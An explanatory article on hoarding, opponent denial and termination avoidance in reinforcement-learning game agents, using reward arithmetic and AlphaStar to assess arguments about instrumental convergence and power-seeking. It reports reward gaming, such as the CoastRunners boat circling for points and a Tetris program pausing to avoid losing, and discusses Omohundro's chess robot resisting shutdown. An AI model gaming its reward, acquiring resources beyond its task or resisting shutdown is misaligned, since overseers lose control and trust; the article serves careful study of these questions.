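# Resource hoarding, opponent denial and termination avoidance in game-playing reinforcement learning agents

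## What counts as hoarding, denial or termination avoidance in a game agent?

Researchers have reported resource hoarding, opponent denial and termination avoidance in programs that play games. Some programs gathered far more than they appeared to need, some put objects beyond an opponent's reach, and some kept a lost game from ending. Most of them learned to play through reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. Writers on AI safety cite these cases because in several of them nobody had directly rewarded gathering, blocking or stalling. They argue that if rewarding results alone can produce such habits, more capable systems may develop larger versions of them. How well the cases support this argument depends on details that short retellings tend to leave out, such as exactly what the agent was rewarded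 for.

### Reinforcement learning in one small game

An invented game can illustrate most of the terms. Two players, red and blue, share a board with ten logs and a river along one edge. A plain bridge needs three logs and takes ten moves to cross, while a wide bridge needs five logs and takes four moves. The first player to reach the far bank wins, and a player who steps into the marsh in the middle of the board loses immediately. Either player may call a recount of the logs, which halts both players for five moves. The game ends in a draw after 100 moves.

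Red is the agent. At each step it receives an observation (the squares near it and the logs in its hands) and selects an action. The board then changes, and red receives a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. Blue's reward is always the negative of red's, so the game is zero-sum. Red's policy, now usually a neural network, is the rule that picks an action based on what red observes. An episode is one play of the game. It runs until a terminal state (a crossing or a fall into the marsh) or the time limit, and then the board resets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, describes the same loop. If what happens next depends only on the current state and action, the problem is called a Markov decision process, which much of the theory assumes.

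Training aims at the return, the total reward from a given step onwards. In the notation of *Robot path planning using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), the discounted return is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.95, a win on the twentieth move is worth about 0.38 at the start of the game, and a win on the fortieth about 0.14. A detour to fetch one more log therefore has a price even when it does not endanger the win. With γ at 1 the detour is free, as long as red still crosses in time and ahead of blue.

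Red's network starts with random weights, so at first red wanders about. Over thousands or millions of episodes, training adjusts the network so that actions followed by higher returns become more likely. In self-play, blue is a current or earlier copy of red, so blue improves as red does. This idea is old in computer chess. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Reinforcement Learning* page describes programs that play themselves, predict the probability of winning at each point in the game, and adjust their weights from those predictions. In the simplest designs, the reward is used only during training, and nothing in the set-up guarantees that the trained network contains anything like the thought "I am trying to cross the river".

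So far red receives only outcome reward, which depends on the result of the game. This can make learning very slow, because a beginner wandering around rarely builds a bridge. Designers often add shaped reward for intermediate steps, say +0.1 for each log red picks up. This changes what an observer can conclude from log-gathering, because red is now rewarded for it directly. Picking up all ten logs brings as much reward as winning, and repeatedly picking up and dropping the same log brings more.

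*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) recounts a similar case from a real game, the boat race CoastRunners, where players also score points by hitting targets along the course. An OpenAI agent found a spot where it could hit three targets repeatedly. It never finished the race, and it scored more than it would have by following the course. An observer who did not know the scoring might have concluded that the agent was trying to keep the race from ending.

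Some game-playing programs choose their moves by search rather than with a trained policy. Such a program can run the game in an emulator, software that imitates a games console and can save and reload its exact state. The program saves the state, tries a sequence of button presses, scores the result, reloads, tries another, and then plays the best sequence it found. The program that paused Tetris just before it would have lost worked this way. Its behaviour came from a scoring rule and a search over the next stretch of play, so it is poor evidence about what agents learn from training on rewards. Some strong systems combine a trained network with search, and training, search or both could explain their behaviour.

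### Three behaviours an observer could check for

Resource hoarding means gathering or keeping more of a resource than the agent needs to reach its rewarded outcome. In the river game, nothing requires more than five logs. Red is hoarding if, over a thousand episodes, it usually collects eight, going back for more when it already has five and a clear path to the bank, and wins with three unspent. If red instead passes up the plain bridge at three logs, collects two more, and builds the wide one, it is saving for a planned build. The two behaviours can look the same midway through a game, because in both cases red could build but keeps gathering. To tell them apart, an observer needs to know how many logs each item requires and how many are left at the end, over enough games that bad luck can't explain the surplus.

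The word "needs" makes that definition hard to apply. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still use extra resources to keep rechecking the count, since each check makes success very slightly more certain. If gathering more resources has no downside, such an agent always has a reason to do it. Red's three spare logs might be similar insurance in a version of the game where bridges sometimes break. It seems cleaner to count unspent logs first and treat insurance as one possible explanation of the surplus than to argue over whether logs that might be useful count as surplus.

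Opponent denial means acting to keep a resource, tool or position from a rival, whether or not the agent uses it. Red denies blue if it carries two logs to a far corner, drops them behind a rock and goes back to its own building. Red does not deny blue merely by picking up a log that blue was walking towards, if that log is the nearest one and red needs it for a bridge. Blue is worse off in both cases, but an action counts as denial only if red would have acted differently with no rival to affect. An observer can check this by walling blue off from the logs and running the same policy again. Taking a log that red does use can still be denial, if red passes a nearer log to take the one beside blue and stops doing so once the wall is up. The altered boards should stay close to those used in training, because a policy never trained against a walled-off opponent may behave oddly for that reason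 alone.

Hoarding and denial can be the same act. If red holds eight of the ten logs, blue has at most two and cannot build anything. If red collects only five once the wall keeps blue from reaching the logs, it was probably taking the other three to block blue. If red still collects eight, it has some other reason for taking the extra logs.

Termination avoidance means acting to delay or prevent the end of an episode, by pausing, stalling or hiding. Red does this if, when blue is one step from the far bank, it keeps calling recounts until move 100 so that the game ends in a draw instead of a loss. A red player who carries five logs the long way round the marsh also prolongs the game and avoids a loss, but this is careful play rather than termination avoidance, because every step brings the bridge closer. Episode length alone doesn't distinguish the two. It helps to check whether the delaying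 action does anything besides delay, whether it happens mostly in positions the agent is about to lose, and whether the same agent finishes promptly when it is ahead.

### What a case could be evidence for

If red hoards in game after game, the most modest interpretation is that hoarding raised its return. One can test this by capping red at five logs and comparing results. If red's win rate falls from 60 to 52 per cent, the extra logs were helping it win. If nothing changes, hoarding may simply be a harmless habit, because training on returns does not discourage behaviour that has no effect on them. Capping a finished policy is a slightly unfair test, since red never learned to play under the cap. Training a fresh agent with the cap in place tests whether other strategies would have done as well, which is a different and often more interesting question.

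A stronger claim is that red represents the logs as a means to crossing. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, say that a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. In some agents this process is explicit. Their example is PlaNet, which generates many candidate action sequences, uses a learned model of the environment to predict where each would lead, and uses a learned reward model to estimate the reward from each. A search program in an emulator does something similar, but only as far ahead as it searches.

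Planning is harder to see in most well-known game agents. A single network might plan implicitly in its weights and activations, or it might have learned a large collection of responses such as "log in view, pick up log". Ngo and colleagues call the extent of implicit planning in such networks an important open question. They cite evidence that the components of planning can appear, including a simple car-racing agent that learned to predict the outcomes of its actions without being trained to predict anything. One natural way to test for planning from outside is to put a finished bridge on the board, so that logs have no use. An agent that collects logs because they lead to a crossing should walk straight over, while an agent with a log-collecting reflex will stop for logs first. Walking straight over would suggest planning but not prove it, because training could also have installed the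 response "bridge in view, cross it".

Someone might instead conclude that red has a general tendency to acquire resources, and would gather coins or territory in another game as it gathers logs in this one. This claim has two versions, which need nearly opposite evidence. In the first, red works out afresh in each game that resources help, and gathers them where they do. In the second, red has come to pursue gathering whether it helps or not. Hendrycks and colleagues call the process that would lead to the second version intrinsification, and compare it with people coming to want money with nothing particular to spend it on. Ngo and colleagues suggest that because many tasks require resources, training across many tasks could keep reinforcing the goal of acquiring them. If red ignores logs once they are useless, that is evidence against the second version, but it doesn't show whether red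 would gather coins in a game where they help. If red keeps collecting useless logs, it could be pursuing resources in general for their own sake, or could just have a narrow habit of collecting logs. A thousand more episodes of the original river game would not separate these possibilities, however lopsided the log counts.

### Instrumental convergence, and why writers cite games for it

The larger worry behind these cases is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would find many of the same things instrumentally valuable, meaning useful for getting something else. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", including self-protection and the acquisition of resources. He defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk*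 (2009), the transcript of his presentation of the paper, he gave the example of a chess robot that should resist being switched off because it could then play no more chess. Bostrom gave the thesis its usual wording in 2012. He wrote that some instrumental values are convergent, in that attaining them would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He added that agents without easy ways of acquiring or using resources may not find acquisition worthwhile, and that competition among agents of similar power affects the thesis in ways he thought poorly understood.

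The three game behaviours match this argument fairly well. Hoarding resembles resource acquisition. Denial has a counterpart in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), where Omohundro argues that acquiring resources quickly also gives an agent a first-mover advantage in preventing others from using them. Termination avoidance resembles self-protection, but less closely, because a stalling agent is usually delaying a bad score rather than its own shutdown. When an episode ends, the board resets and the same policy plays again, so red has not been switched off. Red also cannot observe the switch that could turn it off.

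Writers on this subject use games because the reward is a few lines of readable code, the record of play is complete, and one can rerun the same situation with a single change. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, cites OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, which learned to take control of boxes and ramps although their reward depended only on seeing or staying out of sight. He describes them as rudimentary systems "discovering" that resources are useful, but puts the verb in scare quotes and says it is unclear how much planning to ascribe to them. He adds that nobody was trying to discourage the behaviour, since the experiment appears to have tested whether tool use would emerge. Hendrycks and colleagues make a stronger claim, citing the same agents as proof that reinforcement learning has already produced instrumental goals. The lack of any direct reward for handling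 the boxes supports the modest reading that controlling them raised return. It does not by itself show that the agents thought of the boxes as means to an end, and the term "instrumental goal" makes it easy to confuse the two claims.

A single game is also not enough to support a claim about a wide range of goals. Red has one goal, or at least one reward. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) notes that in Atari games, avoiding virtual death helps both an agent trying to complete the game and one seeking novelty. Two goals are still few, but this is the right kind of comparison because it varies the reward while keeping the environment fixed.

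Philosophers still dispute the thesis itself. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least an element of truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it predicts much unless we know something about the agent's goals. The parts of the thesis also need separate support. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that Turner and colleagues do not argue at length for their suggestion that agents which avoid shutdown will go on to accumulate resources. In games, likewise, stalling when losing does not show what an agent would do with spare resources such as logs.

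## When does taking more, blocking a rival or refusing to finish raise an agent's return?

Hoarding, denial and stalling each raise an agent's return under some rules and lower it under others, and simple arithmetic is often enough to tell which. The easiest starting point is an ideal agent that always takes the action with the highest expected return, which is the average return over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Trained agents fall short of this ideal, sometimes by a long way.

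### Buying early and stopping late

Suppose an agent's reward is the number of coins it holds at the end of a 100-step game. It can pay c coins for a mill that then produces w coins per step. With n steps remaining, the mill changes the final total by

wn − c

so it pays when w times n is greater than c. A mill that costs 30 coins and produces 2 per step breaks even at 15 steps. With 90 steps left it adds 150 coins, and with 20 left it adds 10. With 10 left it loses 10. The best policy therefore expands for most of the game and then stops spending altogether. Someone who watched only the first 80 steps might call the agent greedy, and someone who watched only the last 15 might call it a miser, though one rule produces both.

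If a mill is worth buying at all, it is worth buying now, because every step of waiting forfeits w coins. Demaine, Ito and colleagues (2018), in *Cookie Clicker*, proved a version of this for a popular online game in which players spend cookies on items that generate more cookies. When the aim is to reach M cookies as fast as possible, the best strategy buys each item as soon as the player can afford it, and then enters a waiting phase with no purchases. If cookies currently arrive at rate G, an item that costs y and raises the rate by x is worth buying if and only if

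M/y ≥ 1 + G/x

This rearranges to x × M/(G + x) ≥ y. M/(G + x) is the time needed to reach the target after the purchase, so this is the mill condition again, in which the extra income over the remaining time has to cover the cost. Here, though, each purchase also shortens the remaining time, so eventually another purchase would not earn back its cost.

Suppose the target is 95 cookies, the starting rate is 1 per second, and an item that always costs 10 cookies adds 1 to the rate. The best plan buys eight items and finishes in about 37.7 seconds, compared with 95 seconds with no purchases. Buying seven or nine takes 37.8 seconds. Buying twelve, 50 per cent more than the best plan, takes 38.3 seconds, which is less than 2 per cent slower. Buying far too few items adds a lot of time but buying moderately too many adds very little, so training on finishing time would give an agent only a weak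 incentive to avoid buying too many.

Demaine and colleagues also considered a player who aims to reach a given rate of production. With one type of item, the best strategy is to buy it at every opportunity until the rate reaches the target, with no waiting phase. An agent with a shaped reward for income would face a similar problem, and might seem to build compulsively when it is playing optimally for that reward.

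When reward depends only on the outcome, resources affect an agent's return only by changing its chance of winning. If a win is worth +1, a loss is worth −1 and the agent wins with probability p, its expected return is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. In the version of the river game where bridges sometimes break, suppose a spare log raises red's chance of winning from 90 to 91 per cent, even allowing for what blue does while red fetches it. Before discounting, red's expected return rises from 0.80 to 0.82. With a discount rate of 0.99 per move, a two-move detour to get the log reduces the 0.82 to about 0.804, which is still slightly better than 0.80, but a three-move detour reduces it to 0.796, so red does better without the log.

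Discounting also limits how long an investment can take to pay for itself when an agent is rewarded for each coin as it earns it. With a discount factor of 0.99, an income of w per step that starts on the next step and lasts forever is worth 99w today. The agent should therefore turn down a mill that earns w per step and costs 150w, even with 1,000 steps left to earn the money back.

### When a rival's loss is worth paying for

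In a zero-sum game, anything that lowers the rival's return raises the agent's by the same amount. If the reward is the agent's coins minus the rival's, wrecking a rival's mill is worth as much as building an identical one. Spending 30 coins to stop a mill that produces 2 per step raises the agent's return if more than 15 steps remain and lowers it if fewer remain. If the reward depends only on who wins, harming the rival helps only if it improves the agent's chance of winning. When a win is worth 1 and a loss -1, destroying everything owned by a rival with a 2 per cent chance of winning raises the agent's expected return by at most 0.04, from 0.96 to 1.

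The calculation changes when each player's reward depends only on what it collects itself. Gathering, a fruit-collecting game introduced by Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, has this structure: an apple is worth 1, two hits from a beam remove a rival for a set time, and the hits themselves earn nothing. Removing the rival pays only if the rival was taking apples that the agent could have taken. Let a be the agent's collecting rate with the rival present and b its rate with the rival gone. If the removal lasts L steps, and aiming and firing use up k steps in which the agent collects nothing, firing pays when

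L(b − a) > ka

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) uses a version in which a removed player is out for 25 steps and an apple takes 25 steps to regrow. Suppose the board has only five apples, two players share them equally, and removing a rival takes five steps. Each player normally collects 2.5 apples in 25 steps, or 0.1 per step. An agent that removes its rival gives up half an apple while aiming, then collects all five apples during the rival's absence instead of 2.5, for a net gain of two apples.

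If the board has 100 apples and a player can walk to and pick at most one every two steps, the agent collects 12.5 apples in 25 steps whether or not the rival is there. Firing gains it nothing, and it loses the 2.5 apples it could have picked in the five steps spent firing. Under these assumptions the switch is fairly sharp, since firing raises the agent's return with 20 apples on the board and lowers it with 21.

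Extra players weaken the incentive to remove a rival even under scarcity, because the shooter alone gives up time to do it while all the remaining players share the benefit. With N players splitting a scarce supply equally, removal raises the shooter's return only if L > k(N − 1), where L is the number of steps the rival is gone and k is the number of steps it takes to remove them. A 25-step removal that takes five steps to carry out raises the shooter's return with up to five players and leaves it unchanged with six.

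Shooting can raise an agent's return even when apples are plentiful if the rival also shoots. An agent removed for 25 steps loses 12.5 apples under those conditions. Giving up 2.5 apples to fire first therefore raises its expected return if the rival would otherwise have more than a one-in-five chance of removing it, and firing first prevents that. So an agent that shoots when apples are plentiful could be making a mistake or responding sensibly to a rival that also shoots. An observer could tell which by running the same policy against a rival that never fires.

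### Whether to finish a game

Suppose an agent receives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for stalling until the time limit. If its probability of winning is p, playing on has an expected return of 2p − 1, so stalling is better whenever p is below 0.5. At p = 0.3, for example, playing on has an expected return of −0.4, so the agent stalls. If the designers instead give −0.5 for an unfinished game, the agent plays on at p = 0.3. The penalty lowers the threshold to p = 0.25, but stalling is still better below that.

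*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* sets out the general form. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares a sure outcome B with a gamble that ends well (C) with probability p and badly (A) otherwise. An agent is indifferent when

G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A)

where G is the return. For a self-driving car, B might be staying parked, C arriving, and A crashing on the way. Of nine published reward functions that allowed the comparison, seven gave a higher return to a drive that crashed halfway than to staying parked. Designers evidently do not always check where their threshold lies.

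Discounting gives a losing agent a second reason to delay. With a discount factor of 0.99, a certain loss is worth −1 now but −0.99¹⁰⁰, or about −0.37, if it comes 100 steps later, so delay raises the agent's return even when it cannot escape the loss. Delaying a certain win lowers the return, so a winning agent should finish quickly. Without discounting, delay alone does not change the return in either case.

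Discounting can also undo a penalty for unfinished games. Suppose the agent with p = 0.3 could settle the game at once by playing on, while the time limit is 100 steps away. The 0.5 penalty is discounted to about −0.18, which is better than the −0.4 the agent expects from playing on, so it goes back to stalling. Raising the penalty to 1, the same as a loss, still doesn't deter stalling, which is then worth −0.37. The 0.5 penalty deters stalling only when the limit is at most 22 steps away.

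Reward given at every step can outweigh all of this. Suppose the agent receives r per step, without discounting, and 100 steps are left. At r = −0.01, stalling to the limit returns −1, so the agent with p = 0.3 plays. At r = +0.01, stalling returns 1, as much as a certain win, so even an agent with a 95 per cent chance of winning immediately does better by refusing to finish. If it could win just as easily on the last step, it should wait and collect both rewards. In both cases it prolongs the game from a winning position, contrary to the rule about 2p − 1.

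*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two test problems, each with three states, that show when refusing to finish raises an agent's return. The agent can move back and forth between two of the states until time runs out, or enter the third, which ends the episode. The best policy is to keep moving until time runs out if every step earns +1, and to end the episode immediately if every step earns −1.

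The sign of the reward can matter even when nobody meant to reward survival. In adversarial imitation learning, a second network learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for actions the network mistakes for the expert's. One common formula for this reward is always positive. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) give an example in which the expert goes from a first state to a second and then to the goal. An agent that steps back once and repeats the first move before finishing earns more than the expert unless the reward for that move is below about 0.01, and they calculated it to be about 0.3. They also trained a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, with the same positive reward for every action. It reached roughly a third of the expert's score without any information about the expert, because the episode ends when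 the robot falls, so it could keep collecting reward just by staying upright.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) measured the same bias in episode lengths. With always-positive rewards, episodes ran to the time limit in every environment and the agents failed to learn the tasks. Always-negative rewards worked better where finishing the task was the only way to end an episode. In the GoToDoor task, they produced shorter episodes but also a lower success rate, because agents ended episodes without completing the task. None of these agents faced an opponent, so a long episode is weak evidence that an agent is avoiding defeat unless the sign of its per-step reward is known.

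### What a time limit changes

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes time limits that belong to the task from those that researchers add to make training practical. The 90-minute limit is part of a football match, for example, whereas a walking robot has no natural stopping point, but researchers may reset it every 1,000 steps so that it sees more varied situations.

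When the time limit is part of the task, the best action can depend on the time left. In the Last Moment problem from Pardo and colleagues, an agent can stay in a safe state for no reward or jump for a reward of +1 into a trap that gives −1 on every later step. The best policy is to wait until the final step and then jump. An agent that cannot observe the remaining time cannot do this, so its best option is to stay put. On Hopper, Pardo and colleagues found that an agent given the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the limit to gain distance, which they called a "photo finish". Falling ends the episode, but the agent lost no reward by falling so close to the limit.

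An agent can also appear to hoard because it doesn't know how much time is left. Suppose offers of the 30-coin mill arrive at random moments in the 100-step game, and the agent cannot tell early from late. On average about 50 steps remain, so an offer is worth about 70 coins, and the best single rule is to accept every one, even though those in the last 15 steps lose money. An observer who saw the agent buying mills with five steps left might suspect that it values mills for their own sake, when it only lacks information about the time. Pardo and colleagues point out that agents can sometimes infer the time from other observations, so the observer would need to check for those too.

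When a time limit exists only for training, its effect depends on how the learning algorithm treats the cut-off. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the convention used in a popular software library. Termination means the game reached a state that ends it, and the algorithm gives the future a value of 0. Truncation means time ran out on a game that could have continued, and the algorithm uses an estimate of the final state's value. In the paper's example of a car race, if the last lap terminates the episode, a driver can cross the line on course for a crash, because the episode ends before the crash happens. If the last lap truncates the episode, the driver learns to stay safe beyond the line. *rl-triton* (2026), a more recent library, makes the same distinction.

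Whether the time limit counts as a true ending or as truncation can determine whether red should stall. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, blue will reach the bank in 60 steps however often red delays, and the limit is 40 steps away. Red could also gamble now, with a 0.3 chance of winning. If the limit counts as a true ending, stalling is worth 0, which beats the gamble's −0.4. If it counts as truncation and the value estimates are accurate, red's return from stalling still includes the later loss, discounted to −0.99⁶⁰ or about −0.55, so red should gamble. If red could hold blue off forever, it would still have an incentive to stall under truncation, because an endless stall is worth 0 under either treatment.

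### The best policy and the policy training finds

All of this describes the best policy, but a trained agent may behave differently, even on a problem small enough to solve by hand. Pardo and colleagues built a small grid with two goals, a penalty of 1 per move, no penalty for standing still, and a limit of three steps. The best policy walks to the nearest goal if it can arrive in time and otherwise stays where it is. An agent trained without a clock always set off for the nearest goal, even from squares where it could not arrive in time. Although the best policy for this grid does not need a clock, training without one produced value estimates that mixed episodes with time left and episodes without, which made the unreachable goals look worth pursuing.

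Training can also settle on inaction. When Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper without a clock or discounting, one resulting policy actively stayed in place to collect the bonus for remaining upright, although an agent with a clock earned more reward by moving. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* describes how a learner might get stuck this way. If crashes are heavily penalized and the current policy drives badly, not driving is the better choice for that policy, but a parked car gathers no experience from which to improve. An agent below the stalling threshold can get stuck in the same way. A beginner with p = 0.1 expects −0.8 from playing and 0 from stalling, so it may stop playing before it improves to p = 0.8, and then stall in positions that a better-trained agent would win.

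Implementation details also affect whether an agent prolongs an episode or ends it early. Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of one imitation-learning algorithm on their three-state problems. Two prolonged episodes even when every extra step gave a reward of −1, and the third ended episodes early even when every extra step gave +1. So theorems about optimal policies are not enough to predict what a particular trained agent will do.

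*Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks* (Mohan, 2025) shows how hard it is to tell from an agent's habit whether that habit raises its return. In a tennis simulation, an early agent played defensive lobs on about 84 per cent of its rally shots and won 1 match in 100 against an opponent of medium skill. A later agent, with a different network design and opponents that grew stronger during training, still lobbed on roughly 60 per cent of rally shots but won 98.2 per cent of 500 matches at the same skill level. Mohan attributes the lobbing to a reward that favoured avoiding errors and to the fact that long rallies reduced the reward only slightly. That may explain the later agent's lobbing, but the early agent lobbed more and had an average reward of about −14, compared with about 82 for the later agent.

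## Did strategy-game agents build larger economies than winning required?

AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the strategy game StarCraft II, is the usual example of a game agent that built a larger economy than human experts thought sensible. People who retell the story tend to overstate the evidence, which consists of a remark by the developers and spectators' impressions, neither of which includes worker counts. Rough arithmetic can still show when extra workers would gather more resources than it took to build them, and some of the seemingly excess workers probably did.

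### Workers, mineral patches and raids

A StarCraft II player starts with a small base and a few workers, and loses the game if all their buildings are destroyed. Workers gather minerals and gas, which the player uses to make buildings, soldiers and more workers. Workers and soldiers count towards the same population cap, so once the player reaches the cap, having more workers means having a smaller army.

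A base normally has eight mineral patches, and only one worker can mine a patch at a time. Two workers can take turns with almost no waiting, but a third spends much of its time waiting. According to Blizzard, the game's publisher, a patch is typically saturated at three workers, meaning that more workers bring in no more minerals. Players in the forum thread *When did they change mining?* likewise say that 16 workers is the efficient number for a whole base, that workers 17 to 24 each add less, and that any beyond 24 add nothing. Players who timed an earlier version of the game found that each of the first 16 workers brought in about 42 minerals a minute, and each of the next eight about 18.

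Workers are nearly defenceless, so players often raid them. A few fast units slip past the opposing army, kill as many workers as they can, and then retreat or die. The raider collects no minerals, but the opponent has less to spend for the next few minutes.

### How AlphaStar learned to play

*AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement of the system, describes two stages of training. A neural network first learned to imitate recorded human games, which was enough to beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95 per cent of the time. Copies of this network then played one another in a league for 14 days, while reinforcement learning adjusted each copy according to its results. DeepMind kept adding new competitors and freezing old ones, so newer agents had to keep beating earlier strategies. In December 2018, agents from the league beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa"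 Komincz, 5–0 each. All ten games were on one map, with both sides playing the Protoss, one of the game's three races.

To keep the league varied, DeepMind gave its agents different objectives, such as beating a particular competitor, or beating many competitors while building more of a certain unit. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, explained soon after the matches that most agents' rewards depended only on whether they won or lost, without discounting. He described one exception, an agent that earned 1 for a win, or 2 if it had also built at least one Disruptor, an explosive Protoss unit. A news report on the matches listed massed Disruptors and surplus workers among the choices professionals would question. A bonus like this might explain the Disruptors. DeepMind did not mention a bonus for workers, but an agent rewarded for building an expensive unit would also benefit from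 more income.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version that played all three races and ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players on the European server. Its outcome reward was +1, 0 or −1, again without discounting. In some games the agents also received a reward for following a build order taken from a human game. Throughout league training, they were penalised when their action probabilities differed from those of the imitation-trained network.

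In a simplified test on one map, AlphaStar's full training method reached a rating of 1,540, while an agent trained without human data reached 149, well below the 418 of the game's "very easy" built-in opponent. In that test, playing to win did not by itself teach an agent to run an economy. AlphaStar's habit of building workers could have come from the human games, the league, or both.

If AlphaStar's agents built more workers after league training than the network they started from, despite the penalty for differing from it, the extra workers were probably helping them win. Vinyals and colleagues charted the units their Protoss agents built over the course of training, but removed workers from the chart "for clarity". They did release replays of AlphaStar's online games, including games played by the imitation-only version, so an outside researcher could count the workers.

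In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), Huang, Wu and colleagues trained a successor called ROA-Star, which won 32 of 60 games against three professionals. They rewarded it for winning, for following human build orders and, newly, for scouting that improved its predictions about the opponent. The paper reports which technology buildings the agents chose and how quickly they discovered the opponent's buildings, but not how many workers they built.

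### What "over-extending" could mean

DeepMind reports that agents early in the league favoured risky early attacks. As training went on, these gave way to other strategies, such as "gaining economic strength by over-extending a base with more workers". Whether a base has too many workers depends on the standard. A player who aims for 16 would count 17 as too many, while one who wants every worker to add income would accept up to 24. For hoarding, the relevant standard is the number that gives the best chance of winning, which a player can't determine from the mineral counter. DeepMind's phrase implies that the extra workers made the economy stronger, which fits workers 17 to 24 better than workers beyond 24.

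Workers 17 to 24 are a reasonable purchase even if no raid comes. Each costs 50 minerals and brings in 18 a minute, so it pays for itself in just under three minutes. Games last about ten minutes on average, so these workers meet the previous section's payback condition for much of the game.

Human players often stop at 16 workers per base because they have better uses for the money. The 400 minerals that buy eight more workers would also buy a new base with fresh mineral patches. At the rates above, 64 workers bring in 2,688 minerals a minute on four bases but only 2,304 on three. But a new base takes time to build and is one more place to defend. An agent that puts extra workers on its existing bases gives up some income for a more compact position, and whether this is a good trade depends on how well it defends.

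Extra workers can also be useful when a player is about to open a new base. Suppose a player can build one worker every 15 seconds. Eight spare workers sent to the new base as soon as it opens each earn 42 minerals a minute. A player who only then starts building eight workers spends the same 400 minerals but misses about 378 minerals of income over the next two minutes. A player with 32 workers at one base a minute before the move would then be preparing for the new base rather than hoarding.

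### Spare workers as insurance

Some viewers suggested that AlphaStar built extra workers in case of raids. This could make sense if, for example, a raid killed eight workers at a base, the player could replace one every 15 seconds, and enough time remained for the replacements to earn back their cost.

| Workers before the raid | Income per minute before | Income per minute just after | Cost of the raid |
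|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 672 | 336 | 778 |
| 24 | 816 | 672 | 562 |
| 32 | 816 | 816 | 0 |

Replacing the workers killed in the raid takes 400 minerals, and the player loses income until the replacements are built. The player who had 32 workers before the raid needs no replacements, because the remaining 24 already bring in the maximum income.

The last eight workers cost 400 minerals and earn nothing unless a raid comes, in which case they save 562. Counting minerals alone, they are worth buying only if the chance of such a raid is above about 71 per cent. Going from 16 workers to 24 is much easier to justify, because those eight workers earn income before any raid and also reduce the damage if one comes.

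An agent rewarded for winning may be right to buy spare workers at much lower odds of a raid, because the value of minerals changes during a game. Losing half its income just before an attack could decide the game, whereas spending 400 minerals in a quiet period might barely affect it. If buying the workers lowers the agent's chance of winning by 1 percentage point, but having them restores 10 points when a raid comes, they are worth buying as long as the chance of a raid is above 10 per cent. The agent may also need higher odds of a raid to justify the workers, because the same 400 minerals would buy four Zealots, the basic Protoss soldier, and these could decide the game if the opponent attacks the army instead.

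How many spare workers an agent needs also depends on what it knows. Huang and colleagues concluded from released replays of the later AlphaStar that it rarely scouted effectively and responded poorly to unusual strategies. A player who doesn't scout can't wait to see a raid coming before building defences, so it has to prepare for raids in every game. Building spare workers might therefore have been a good policy for AlphaStar, even if it would be a poor one for a professional who scouts well. AlphaStar would then resemble the agent in the previous section that buys mills too late because it cannot see the clock.

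### Raids on the opponent's workers

DeepMind also describes agents later in training sacrificing two Oracles, flying units that kill workers quickly, to disrupt the opponent's workers and economy. This is clearer evidence of denial than the worker surplus is of hoarding. The attacker loses two valuable units and gains no minerals from the dead workers, so the raid helps the attacker only by harming the opponent. But raiding workers is an ordinary human tactic, and AlphaStar could have learned it from the recorded games. The league may only have refined when to raid and how much to sacrifice.

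Two Oracles cost 300 minerals and 300 gas, which seems reasonable for a raid. If they kill eight workers at a base with 16, the opponent loses 778 minerals, more than the 600 units of minerals and gas the attacker spent. At a base with 24 workers, the opponent loses 562, slightly less than the attacker spent. Killing eight surplus workers at a base with 32 has no immediate effect on income. In a league where agents raid often, spare workers become more valuable, and as more agents keep them, raids become less profitable. AlphaStar's habits of raiding and keeping spare workers may have developed partly in response to each other, though this is speculation without counts of workers and raids at different points in training.

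*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) describes a fight in AlphaStar's second game against MaNa in which it attacked MaNa's workers after defeating most of his army. Killing workers at that point may have added little to AlphaStar's chance of winning, but it would have made it harder for MaNa to rebuild and come back.

### Did the extra workers help AlphaStar win?

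Some commentators at the time saw crowded mineral lines as a beginner's mistake that AlphaStar got away with, while others wondered whether it had found something professionals had missed. Almost two years later, after about a thousand more games in the Global StarCraft II League, a leading professional competition in South Korea, a forum user knew of no professional there who had adopted extra workers as a defence against raids. Professionals had sometimes built surplus workers for other reasons, such as moving them to a new base.

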